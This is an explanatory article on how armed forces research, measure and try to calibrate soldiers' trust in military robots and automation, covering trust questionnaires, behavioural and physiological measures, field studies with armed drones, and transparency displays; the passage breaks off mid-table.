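# Designing soldiers' trust in military robots: methods and ethics

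## Why armed forces try to shape soldiers' trust in robots

Military robots are uncrewed vehicles, aircraft and vessels, together with the software that directs them. Armed forces use them to look for mines and bombs, watch an area for hours at a time, carry supplies and sometimes attack. Someone sends each robot out, reads its reports and decides whether to act on them, and that decision depends partly on whether the person trusts the robot. For more than a decade the United States Department of Defense has paid psychologists and engineers to study when soldiers, sailors and aircrew trust robots, and how to change that trust.

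Armed forces have practical reasons to shape soldiers' trust in robots. A force wastes the money it spent on a working robot if the crew switches it off. People can also die when a crew defers to a robot that is wrong, as they did in 2003 when highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft.

### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

The more a robot does without a person, the more its user has to trust it. A person steers a remote-controlled robot throughout, usually while watching its camera feed. A supervised robot does the task itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous robot carries out its assigned mission without anyone approving each step.

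The Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, makes a related distinction between two styles of teamwork in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). In "remote presence," the soldier sees and acts through the machine in real time. With a "taskable agent," the soldier hands over a mission and turns to other work until the machine comes back. The board called trust a major factor in whether forces adopt taskable agents. This makes sense because a soldier who is looking elsewhere cannot catch an error as it happens.

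A 2012 Pentagon directive, which the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) summarises, classifies weapons by their autonomy. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human operator selects and authorises the specific targets. A human-supervised autonomous weapon can engage targets itself, but an operator can end the engagement. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

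Real machines often don't fit neatly into these categories. A drone may hold its own course between waypoints while one person works the camera and another decides whether to strike. In 2012 the board advised the Pentagon to drop its "levels of autonomy" because one system can operate at several levels at once. Soldiers, too, may have good reason to trust one function of a robot but not another. When the board returned to the subject in 2016, the Pentagon owned more than 11,000 uncrewed aircraft, about 40 per cent of all its aircraft, but the vast majority of its uncrewed systems still ran by remote control. Much of the early work on trust was preparation for machines that few soldiers had yet encountered.

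### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most of this research builds on Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another human) will help achieve the person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. By this definition, a soldier who knows exactly what a robot will do, or who has nothing to lose, does not need to trust it.

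Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See separated these meanings using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treated trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour, which here means that the soldier uses the robot, follows its advice or leaves it unsupervised.

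An operator may trust an automatic function but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A soldier who has too much to do, or is under orders, may also rely on a machine he or she doubts. This makes it hard to infer trust from a log of who pressed which button, or to predict what people will do from a questionnaire about trust.

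A robot's trustworthiness is how well and how predictably it performs in the conditions at hand. People judge it from three kinds of information, which Lee and See label performance, process and purpose. For a mine-hunting robot, performance would be its record of finding mines, process would be how its sensors and search pattern work, and purpose would be what its designers built it for, perhaps searching paved roads rather than ploughed fields. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A soldier who knows only the robot's record cannot tell whether a failure was bad luck or a sign that the robot is on terrain it was not built for.

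*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for errors in how people rely on automation. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is rejecting a machine that would have helped.

Civilian transport offers clear cases of misuse. When an automated navigation system failed aboard the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a simulator test with 25 pilots. When an automated alert warned of an engine fire, all the pilots shut the engine down, even though every other engine reading was normal. They also missed 55 per cent of the incorrect entries and other automation failures that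 the experimenters had planted. Psychologists class the shutdown as an error of commission, in which people follow a wrong cue, and the missed failures as errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

The military example of disuse concerns the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone that the US Army flew for many years. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes the drone's automatic landing function as highly reliable, but Army operators have rejected it and landed the aircraft by hand, following a complex checklist that gives them more chances to make a mistake. The paper, from the Army's aeromedical laboratory, mentions this in passing and gives no figures for how often operators refused the function or how often either kind of landing ended badly. In 2012, the Defense Science Board had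 also listed automated take-off and landing among proven functions that the forces underused, but it observed that their use varied from one platform to another, so distrust among operators can be only part of the explanation.

### Calibrated trust, and what "90% accurate" means

Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness. Too much trust (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and too little (undertrust) can lead to disuse. Working out the right amount is harder than this definition suggests, and the figure a soldier hears in a briefing can be misleading.

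Take a detector that catches 90% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Suppose that 1 contact in 20 is hostile. Out of 1,000 contacts the detector then produces these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector gets 900 of the 1,000 contacts right, so "90% accurate" is true. But of its 140 alerts only 45 concern a hostile contact. As a formula, the chance that an alert is right is

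(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32%.

Harmless contacts are so common that a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the few hostile contacts do. A soldier who hears "90% accurate" and assumes each alert is 90% likely to be right trusts it almost three times as much as is warranted. The same soldier trusts the detector too little when it gives no alert. Only 5 of the 860 contacts it passes over are hostile, so it is right about more than 99% of them.

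How much a soldier should trust a detector's alerts also depends on the surroundings. An alert from the same detector is right 90% of the time where half of all contacts are hostile, but only about 8% of the time where 1 in 100 is. Trust that suited last week's patrol may therefore be far too high for this week's.

Lee and See have terms for these complications. Trust has functional specificity when it distinguishes one function of a machine from another, for example when a soldier trusts the detector's silence more than its alerts. It has temporal specificity when it follows changes from one moment or situation to the next. It has good resolution when large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust.

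Resolution can be poor even among trained people. Wilson and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators a 60-minute simulated search with an aid that pointed out possible targets. The aid was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the other half. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, though on individual questions the operators with the better aid rated it more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when in doubt. The pandemic kept the experiment below its planned 34 participants, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the researchers had tried to produce a gap in trust and expected a large one, which the questionnaires did not show. Two machines with the same stated accuracy can also deserve quite different amounts of trust, because the 90% here appears to mean something different from the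 detector's 90%. The researchers defined a false positive as an alert with no target, which suggests that nine in ten alerts were correct.

Even perfect calibration doesn't determine how a soldier should act. A 32% chance that a contact is hostile is a good reason to take cover and look again, but it is far too low to justify firing.

### How trust became a defence programme

The Pentagon took up soldiers' trust in robots in response to a complaint about slow adoption. It had rushed robots to the front during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and units often first learned to use them in combat. In a 2012 study, the Defense Science Board listed operators' lack of trust among the barriers that kept the forces from getting full value out of autonomy. It recommended, among other remedies, training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems".

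The board had also found poor design, describing "brittle" automation that had created new kinds of failure, including friendly-fire deaths. Some of the operators' distrust may therefore have been justified. Training that builds trust corrects undertrust, but if a robot is bad, the training makes people use it without fixing its faults.

Research funding followed the board's study. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a Pentagon briefing by Bornstein (2015), starts from that study and lists an Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, which paid for experiments, including some on a simulated robotic mule that accompanies an infantry squad. The Army Research Laboratory studied how soldiers respond to automated driving. In one experiment, which Konaev and colleagues recount, researchers sorted people into four groups by background, personality, response to uncertainty and first impressions of the automation.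 The groups' facial expressions differed as the vehicle drove, and the researchers concluded that changing the display might help some people and be unnecessary for others.

The US Air Force had an office for studying trust in machines, the Human Trust and Interaction Branch at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Its technical adviser, the psychologist Joseph Lyons, told Giardina (2016), in *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust*, that the team studied factors ranging from stable traits, such as personality, to people's preferences for interacting with machines. In 2015 the Air Force announced a research contract that it expected to be worth $7.5 million. According to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* (2015), the Air Force wanted research on how to take the "socio-emotional elements" of trust between human teammates and "inject them into human-robot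 teams".

The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected to this talk of machines with awareness and intent, and argued that people, including soldiers, already trust machines too much. He thought research was lacking on how to keep people in deliberate control, particularly of weapons. Daryl Mayer, an Air Force spokesman, replied that the branch wanted "appropriate" trust, not simply more of it. The two positions are closer than they sound, since research on appropriate trust ought to cover the cases that worried Sharkey. But a plan to inject the feelings of comradeship into a team with a robot does not seem intended to reduce anyone's trust in it.

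Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-in-command, made the strategic argument in a Washington speech in December 2015 (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). He said Russia and China were closing in on the American lead in guided weapons. Work argued that the United States looks for a technical and organisational advantage to offset such rivals' strengths, rather than matching them tank for tank. Battlefield nuclear weapons had provided that advantage in the 1950s, and precision weapons had done so from the 1970s. The next advantage would come from "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", driven by artificial intelligence. Work pointed to the speed of the fighting in eastern Ukraine, where commanders reported artillery strikes within minutes of switching on their radios. If a strategy depends on people and machines fighting as teams, soldiers' unwillingness to work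 with the machines threatens that strategy.

The Defense Science Board had earlier listed trust among several obstacles, but by 2016 it had made trust central to its advice, calling it "core" to wider adoption. It now said that designers had to make systems trustworthy and make it easy for people to see, during a mission, whether a system was still working within its competence. The board warned that both too much trust and too little would lead forces to misapply the machines. It also now considered the trust of testers, lawmakers and the public, as well as that of operators and commanders.

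Despite this attention, the research field remained small. Konaev and colleagues searched the Pentagon's science and technology budget for 2020 and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and in 11 of 287 on AI. A word count understates the amount of relevant research, because many projects on reliability or explanation bear on trust without using the term. Konaev and colleagues attributed the gap to a preference for engineering over the study of people, partly because trust is hard to measure.

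The newest institution, the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), works on measuring trust. The Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute founded it in 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* attributes its founding to the lack of established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems. Lee and See had set out the concept of calibrated trust nineteen years earlier. As part of the same effort, an Army armaments laboratory took on developing trust measurement standards for weapons that contain AI, according to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

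More recent Air Force work leans towards training. The Air Force Research Laboratory's newsletter *Fight's On!* (2025) lists a research line on "co-learning" for teams of people and machines. In October 2025 DAGSI, an Ohio graduate-research institute, advertised an Air Force-sponsored research topic for the coming year. The topic, *Making Do with More* (2025), covers what training people need before they team up with AI and which people are likely to team up with it.

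Konaev and colleagues warned that NATO forces may struggle to operate together if commanders in some member countries trust AI less than others do. It is unclear how large such national differences are. In one survey of 18,000 adults, 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans, but an earlier study of attitudes to robots found Americans the most positive of the nationalities it compared.

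### The machine or the soldier, more trust or better trust

A choice that runs through the whole subject is whether to change the machine or the soldier. Engineers prefer to change the machine, or to "build trust into the system", as Konaev and colleagues put it. For example, a driver in a convoy of partly uncrewed trucks needs to know what the truck behind will do when it meets an obstacle, so designers give the truck a way to signal this to the driver. Psychologists and trainers work on the soldier instead, through briefings, practice and sometimes conditioning. The Army's experiment with automated driving suggests that neither approach is enough alone because people respond differently to the same machine.

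The other choice is whether to raise trust or to calibrate it. Sponsors do not always distinguish between the two. In 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA staged simulated dogfights between a human pilot and an AI program. CSET reports that the manager in charge said the event was "all about increasing trust in AI". Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, caution that more trust is not a proper goal if it leads operators to use a machine when they should not.

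Put together, the choices give four kinds of method:

| | Raising trust | Calibrating trust |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the machine | A friendly voice or a likeable shape | A display of how uncertain the robot is |
| Changing the soldier | A briefing that praises the robot | Practice that includes the robot's failures |

Whether raising soldiers' trust is a mistake depends on how much they already trust the machine. The Shadow operators trusted the landing function too little, so more trust would have been better calibrated. The soldier with the detector needs to trust its alerts less and the absence of an alert more, which a general appeal to trust the machine cannot achieve. Trusting people are also not always careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

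Making a robot more reliable increases how much trust it deserves, unlike giving it a friendly voice, which sounds just as friendly when a sensor fails.

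## How trust in a robot is measured

To find out whether a display or briefing changed a soldier's trust in a robot, researchers use questionnaires, observe how the soldier uses the robot, and record bodily signals such as eye movements and heart rate. These measures can give conflicting results. In one Army experiment, pilots' trust ratings did not predict how much they would use the automation.

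### Questionnaires

Researchers often measure trust with a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. After working with a machine, people rate twelve statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and others express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) explains that researchers can combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately. The choice can matter because a soldier who is confident in a robot's navigation but wary of its gun may get the same middling combined score as a soldier who has no opinion of the robot.

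Some people trust machines in general more readily than others do. To account for this, researchers often have people complete the Adapted Propensity to Trust Questionnaire before they use the automation. Its six items include "Generally, I trust automated agents".

In 2016, Kristin Schaefer published a scale designed to measure trust in robots. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully or malfunction. A researcher can then compare the estimate with the robot's actual record, which is impossible with a rating of 5 out of 7. But a single percentage can still hide a serious mistake, as with the detector that was right about 90% of all contacts but only 32% of its alerts.

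In 2020, Wojton and colleagues introduced the Trust of Automated Systems Test, a questionnaire of nine statements. Some are about how well the person understands the system, and others are about how well it performs. Separating the two is useful because a soldier who understands a robot and rates its performance poorly may be judging it accurately.

Mezzacappa and colleagues, who study trust in armed robots for the Army, object that researchers validated these questionnaires mainly on civilians, or on young military personnel with little operational experience. The statements are also too general for their purpose, and none concerns whether a robot will shoot at its own side.

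A questionnaire also measures trust at only one moment. If a soldier stops trusting a robot halfway through a patrol and regains confidence before the end, a form completed afterwards may show nothing unusual. In laboratory studies, volunteers also usually have little to lose. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human–Robot Interaction* reports that researchers often overlook this requirement when they study people and robots. Someone who risks nothing when a simulated robot fails may be rating its competence, but is hardly trusting it in the way a soldier on patrol would.

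### What raises measured trust

Researchers have nonetheless used such measurements to compare the influences on trust. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, combined the results of earlier studies for the Army Research Laboratory. They collected 168 articles and kept 19, rejecting those that concerned something other than a robot, contained no data, did not measure trust or left out the necessary statistics.

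These studies produced two kinds of result. Some reported a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how closely trust rises and falls with something else. Others were experiments that compared groups of people. For these, Hancock and colleagues used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

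The average *d* across the experiments is 0.71. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means a typical person in the more trusting group reports more trust than about 76% of people in the other group.

| Influence on trust | Correlation *r* (studies) | Experimental effect *d* (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All influences | +0.26 (10) | +0.71 (11) |
| The robot, overall | +0.24 (8) | +0.67 (8) |
| The robot's performance | +0.34 (5) | +0.71 (2) |
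| The robot's attributes | +0.03 (5) | +0.47 (8) |
| The environment | +0.11 (4) | +0.47 (5) |
| The person | +0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

"Performance" includes reliability and false alarms. "Attributes" include the robot's personality, its closeness to the person and any human-like features. The environment includes the task, the team and its culture.

Wilson and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that a robot's performance affects trust more than the user's characteristics or the robot's other attributes do. The correlations support this claim. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that is associated with the other factor, which is about 12% for performance and 0.1% for attributes. The experiments are less decisive because the figure for performance comes from only two studies and attributes also had a sizeable effect. A robot's looks or manner can evidently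 raise trust by almost half a standard deviation without improving its performance.

The results also varied widely between studies. Chance differences between samples accounted for only 5% of the variation among the correlations and 36% among the experimental effects. By a common rule of thumb, they should account for at least 75% before researchers treat a set of studies as measuring one effect. The averages therefore probably combine situations where the same influence matters to quite different degrees.

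The near-zero figures in the last row come from only two experiments, so it isn't safe to conclude from them that the person hardly matters. Wilson and colleagues also describe a 2016 meta-analysis of trust in automation more broadly, in which people's confidence in the automation, attitudes towards it and commitment to it had about as large an effect on trust as its capability and behaviour. Hancock and other colleagues later set out to expand the 2011 review in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021).

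A positive effect in the table means only that people trusted the robot more. If the robot was unreliable, the increase was overtrust.

### What people do with the machine

Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire, and an experimenter can record it without interrupting the task. In 2023 the Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reviewed trust measures for use in military aviation and rated behavioural measures most highly. Ranes and colleagues list five behavioural measures, but the behaviour each one records can have causes other than trust.

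| Measure | What the operator does | A reason other than trust or distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Follows the automation's recommendation | Is too busy to check it |
| Delegation | Hands over a task that he or she could do by hand | Finds the task tedious |
| Intervention | Overrides the automation or takes manual control | Wants to practise |
| Not overriding | Leaves the automation alone, even when it errs | Did not notice the error |
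| Response time | Acts sooner or later after an alert | Was looking elsewhere |

Some researchers infer trust from such behaviour, using mathematical models that update the estimate during the mission. Others use reaction-time tests to try to measure people's attitudes to robots without relying on their stated opinions.

Ranes and colleagues tested how well stated trust and behaviour agree. They recruited 17 Army aviators, who had flown about 2,190 hours on average, for a desktop simulation. Each pilot had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. Automation was available for all four tasks. The researchers counted switching it on unprompted as delegation. If the pilot's performance slipped, a prompt appeared on the screen, and switching the automation on in response counted as compliance. The software also logged how long the automation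 stayed on. The pilots completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

The pilots filled in the propensity questionnaire before the trials and the Jian checklist after each one. Pilots who tended to trust automation in general gave the simulated automation higher ratings. But neither questionnaire predicted whether pilots delegated, whether they complied or how long they left the automation on.

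The type of task was a much better guide to whether pilots would use the automation. Pilots delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were more likely to follow prompts when they were working harder, rating their mental workload at 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Pilots who switched the automation on unprompted tended to keep it on longer than those who did so after a prompt.

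The pilots' task score rose by about one point for every additional 10 percentage points of time they had the automation on. But the work did not feel any easier, possibly because they kept checking what the automation was doing. They used the 70% version about as much as the 90% version, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough.

Seventeen pilots are too few to show that trust has no effect on use. With that sample size, a correlation between a pilot's general trust and later behaviour would have to reach roughly 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a weaker one. The trials were also short, and nobody was in danger. The results do show that a trust rating is a poor substitute for watching what pilots do, at least in a busy simulation where the task and workload strongly influence their behaviour.

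### When a better machine does not get a better score

A few years earlier, Wilson and colleagues at the same laboratory wanted a dependable way to create high and low trust so that they could study how fatigue affects it. Their 22 drone operators gave much the same trust ratings whether their target detector was 90% or 70% accurate. Previous research had led the team to expect a difference of *d* = 1.0, but they found less than 0.2.

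Each group had only 11 people, so an estimate close to zero is compatible with a true *d* anywhere from about −0.7 to almost +1. Wilson and colleagues also report *t* = 3.0 and *p* = .77 for the Jian checklist, which cannot both be correct. The decimal point in *t* is probably misplaced, since a *t* of 0.30 would match the *p* value and the tiny effect.

The study's design may have made a difference in trust hard to detect. Each operator searched a busy civilian area for an important target while the detector flagged possible armoured personnel carriers. The researchers told operators to check every alert and report whether a vehicle was there. An operator who follows that instruction behaves the same way whether or not they trust the detector. Each operator also saw only one version of the detector and had nothing to compare it with.

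An hour's experience may not have been enough either. Suppose one operator sees ten alerts from the 90% detector and another sees ten from the 70% detector. On average the first gets one false alert and the second gets three. But there is about a 19% chance that the second sees no more false alerts than the first, and so has no reason to trust their detector less.

The groups did differ on two individual questions, by 0.91 points on the detector's consistency and by 1.36 points on the statement "When I am uncertain about a decision, I believe the system rather than myself." The second question concerns reliance in a specific situation, so it may be more informative than an average over a dozen general statements. The difference may also be due to chance, because a researcher who looks at enough separate questions will usually find a difference somewhere.

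Fatigue seemed to matter as well. The operators took part in the evening, after a duty day that began at about 5.30 a.m. The least tired trusted the 90% detector only 0.41 points more than the 70% one, while the most tired trusted it 5.02 points more. Wilson and colleagues concluded that tired operators pay more attention to accuracy when deciding how much to trust a machine. This is possible, but the analysis divided 22 people into six groups, an average of fewer than four in each. The researchers also recorded how often operators clicked on the detector's suggestions, but they published results only for what operators said about the detector.

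### Eyes, heart and workload in a dogfight

DARPA turned to sensors in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme because they can keep recording during a dogfight, when a pilot cannot fill in a form. ACE was behind the 2020 contest between a human pilot and AI. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the programme aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust in combat autonomy. The idea is for pilots to eventually manage a wider battle while software flies the aircraft. The basic question for University of Iowa researchers, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, is whether pilots trust the AI or take back the controls.

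In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, the Iowa researchers Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of trust during real flights. Nine pilots went through nine scenarios in which an autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot worked on a mission-management task and monitored the agent. The team recorded how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload. A pilot who trusts the autonomy can be expected to leave it on, check it less and have more attention to spare for the mission.

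Highland and colleagues compared these signs with conventional trust questionnaires to validate them. This is a reasonable first step, but if questionnaire answers do not predict what pilots do, agreement with a questionnaire cannot show that a gaze measure will. The researchers also acknowledged that they still had to work out whether a reading meant appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust. A pilot who rarely checks an excellent autopilot would produce the same reading as one who rarely checks a dangerous autopilot.

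According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the first phase of the DARPA programme modelled pilots' trust from their interactions and physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting software could do, which is essential for calibrating trust.

A later Iowa experiment tried to redirect pilots' attention as well as measure it. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, again used real flights, but this time the autonomy only appeared to be in control. They recorded gaze, head position and workload, and tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With the system on, pilots performed better, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more, though the added trust was a benefit only if the autonomy warranted it.

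Ranes and colleagues were more sceptical of bodily signals. They recorded their pilots' heart activity and eye movements but left them out of the analysis of trust. The physiological measures that their laboratory had judged practical for aviation all track arousal, which the researchers regard as closer to stress than to trust. A pilot's heart may race in a dogfight because of the autopilot, but the enemy is at least as likely a cause. Gaze is similarly ambiguous, since pilots may stop checking the autopilot because they trust it or because another task has taken up all their attention.

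### Soldiers with armed drones and robot dogs

CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust, measured trust outside the laboratory. As part of this work, an Army armaments laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, who used or watched armed robots, mainly small drones and four-legged machines. Mezzacappa and colleagues describe six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
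|---|---|---|
| Table-top wargame | 13 | Played two attack scenarios without robots, then with 4 armed quadrupeds and 5 lethal drones, then with 8 and 10 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled drones and took them apart, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a lethal drone and a lethal quadruped in simulated missions |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks; 11 of them trained with and deployed a lethal drone |
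| Engineering integration event | 23 | Took part in platoon exercises with a quadruped and AI mission-planning software |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 used a lethal drone with training rounds, and 6 used an armed quadruped |

The researchers reused terrain and scenarios from the wargame in the virtual environment, along with mistakes that people and machines had made in the wargame and the mock battles. In the force-on-force exercise, they measured trust four times: before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. This let them follow changes that a single questionnaire at the end would have missed.

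Equipment failures disrupted the live-fire event. The researchers had divided the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with different degrees of success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The quadruped also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users zeroed the weapon (aligned its sights with where it shoots) and completed a round of practice. The team had hoped they would fire live rounds at static targets. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones "an important data point on Soldier trust". The breakdowns are also evidence of how trustworthy the drones were, so a soldier whose trust fell that day had good reason.

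The laboratory also wrote its own questionnaire, with advice from a major and a sergeant first class through the military academy at West Point. Soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier they would rely on in combat. The questions covered staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out orders to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers gave ratings from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false and wrote short answers.

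The new questionnaire covers concerns that the general questionnaires leave out, but this doesn't show that it measures trust. The researchers checked it with a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways. In a good trust questionnaire, the questions about trust should group together and point in the same direction. The researchers extracted four groups from answers collected in the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the integration event. The first concerned whether the robot followed the mission plan and functioned properly, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. They called the fourth "odd" because its questions were positive about trust but loaded negatively, as though agreeing with them counted against whatever the group represented.

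Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They partly blamed confusing questions and "double-barreled" ones that combine two issues. The data may also have contributed, because the three events involved at most 67 soldiers, which is few for a factor analysis, and the soldiers had used different machines in different settings. The comparison with a battle buddy also complicates the measure, since a soldier can prefer a human comrade and still trust the robot enough to send it round a corner.

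The laboratory also has evidence from researchers who lived alongside soldiers for a month, starting before the soldiers had trained on the new equipment. The researchers put body cameras on operators and audio recorders on commanders and operators, and filmed missions and the discussions afterwards. The recordings could show what a soldier was worried about when he or she took over from a drone. In 2025 the researchers were still analysing them, and full interpretation depended on future funding. Mezzacappa and colleagues published no figures for how much the soldiers trusted any of the robots.

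CaTE issued guidance before it had a validated questionnaire for soldiers. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an online research record, dates its guidebook to 11 April 2025. In it, Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice recommend ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine learning, and cover both the weapon's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. In a presentation on the Pentagon's work, Sablon (2025) listed among the centre's projects a framework of calibrated metrics and experiments in which soldiers help to set requirements for trust. Later that year, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), for people who test such systems during development, described measures of how people and autonomous machines work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

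### Why a trust score makes a poor target

A programme that aims to raise soldiers' average trust rating for a robot from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale might succeed without changing how anyone uses the robot. It might also fail even after engineers had made the robot much more accurate, if the soldiers had too little experience with it to notice. If the robot deserved only a 4, success would leave soldiers' trust worse calibrated than before.

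Setting a target for behaviour instead avoids some of these problems, but the choice of which behaviour to count matters. Suppose two operators use an aid that makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall compliance | 80% | 80% |

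Both operators follow the aid in 80 of 100 decisions, and the aid is right in 80 of them. Operator A follows all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice, so makes no mistakes. Operator B follows right and wrong advice at the same rate and makes 32 mistakes, 16 by following wrong advice and 16 by rejecting right advice. Operator B would have made only 20 mistakes by always following the aid.

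A programme that aims to calibrate operators' trust has to count separately how often they accept bad advice from the system and how often they reject good advice. Questionnaires can help explain these mistakes. If operators reject good advice and also report that they do not understand the system, they may need training. If they understand it well and still expect it to fail, engineers should find out whether the operators are right.

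Counting the mistakes requires a record of when the robot was right. Researchers have this record in an experiment because they planted the errors themselves. After a real patrol, soldiers may never learn whether a contact the robot did not flag was hostile.

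## Telling the soldier what the robot is doing and why

Soldiers often cannot check after a patrol whether a robot was right, so they have to judge it while it is working. Engineers can help by giving the robot a display that shows its goals, its reasoning, the results it expects and how uncertain they are. Researchers call this transparency. Transparency can lower trust as well as raise it, unlike a friendly voice. If the display shows that a robot planned its route from an old weather report, the soldier has a good reason to choose another route.

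### Three levels of information

Designers often use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, from the Army Research Laboratory, to decide what to display. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) based the model on a theory that people keep track of a changing situation by noticing what is there, working out what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The model lists what an "agent" (a robot or a planning program) has to display to support each of these.

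Level 1 covers the robot's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the plan, including constraints such as fuel, terrain or a no-fly zone. Level 3 covers what the robot predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

Suppose a supply robot turns off a track. Level 1 information shows the new route. Level 2 shows that the robot turned because of mud ahead. Level 3 shows that the detour will use another tenth of the battery, and that this is a rough estimate because the robot has no recent data about the ground. A soldier who has just walked the track and found it dry can see that the robot's reason is wrong, but would have to guess why it turned if the screen showed only the new route.

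A display doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues thought that someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result. They also wrote that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because a person who learns that a robot is unreliable ought to trust it less. They wanted people to accept the robot's correct suggestions and override the wrong ones. Even an operator who rightly overrides a bad plan can replace it with another bad one.

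*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), written while Lyons worked for the Air Force, had already proposed a broader list. It includes the robot's information about the person, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the person is tired or overloaded. It also includes the robot's limits in particular surroundings. In one example, a search robot warns that its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in mountains, so the team can send people or another machine instead. Lyons suggested that training could convey a robot's purpose and its methods of analysis. A crew that has already learned about them has less to read during a mission.

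### The squad robot's screen

The Army laboratory tested the SAT model on the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot decides whether to move on, go round an obstacle or seek cover, and a soldier follows its progress on a screen. The designers changed the screen between experiments, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's research, describes the later version.

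| Level | Early screen | Later screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the robot is doing | Green, yellow or red icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications | Its location, goal and resources, and what it has detected around it |
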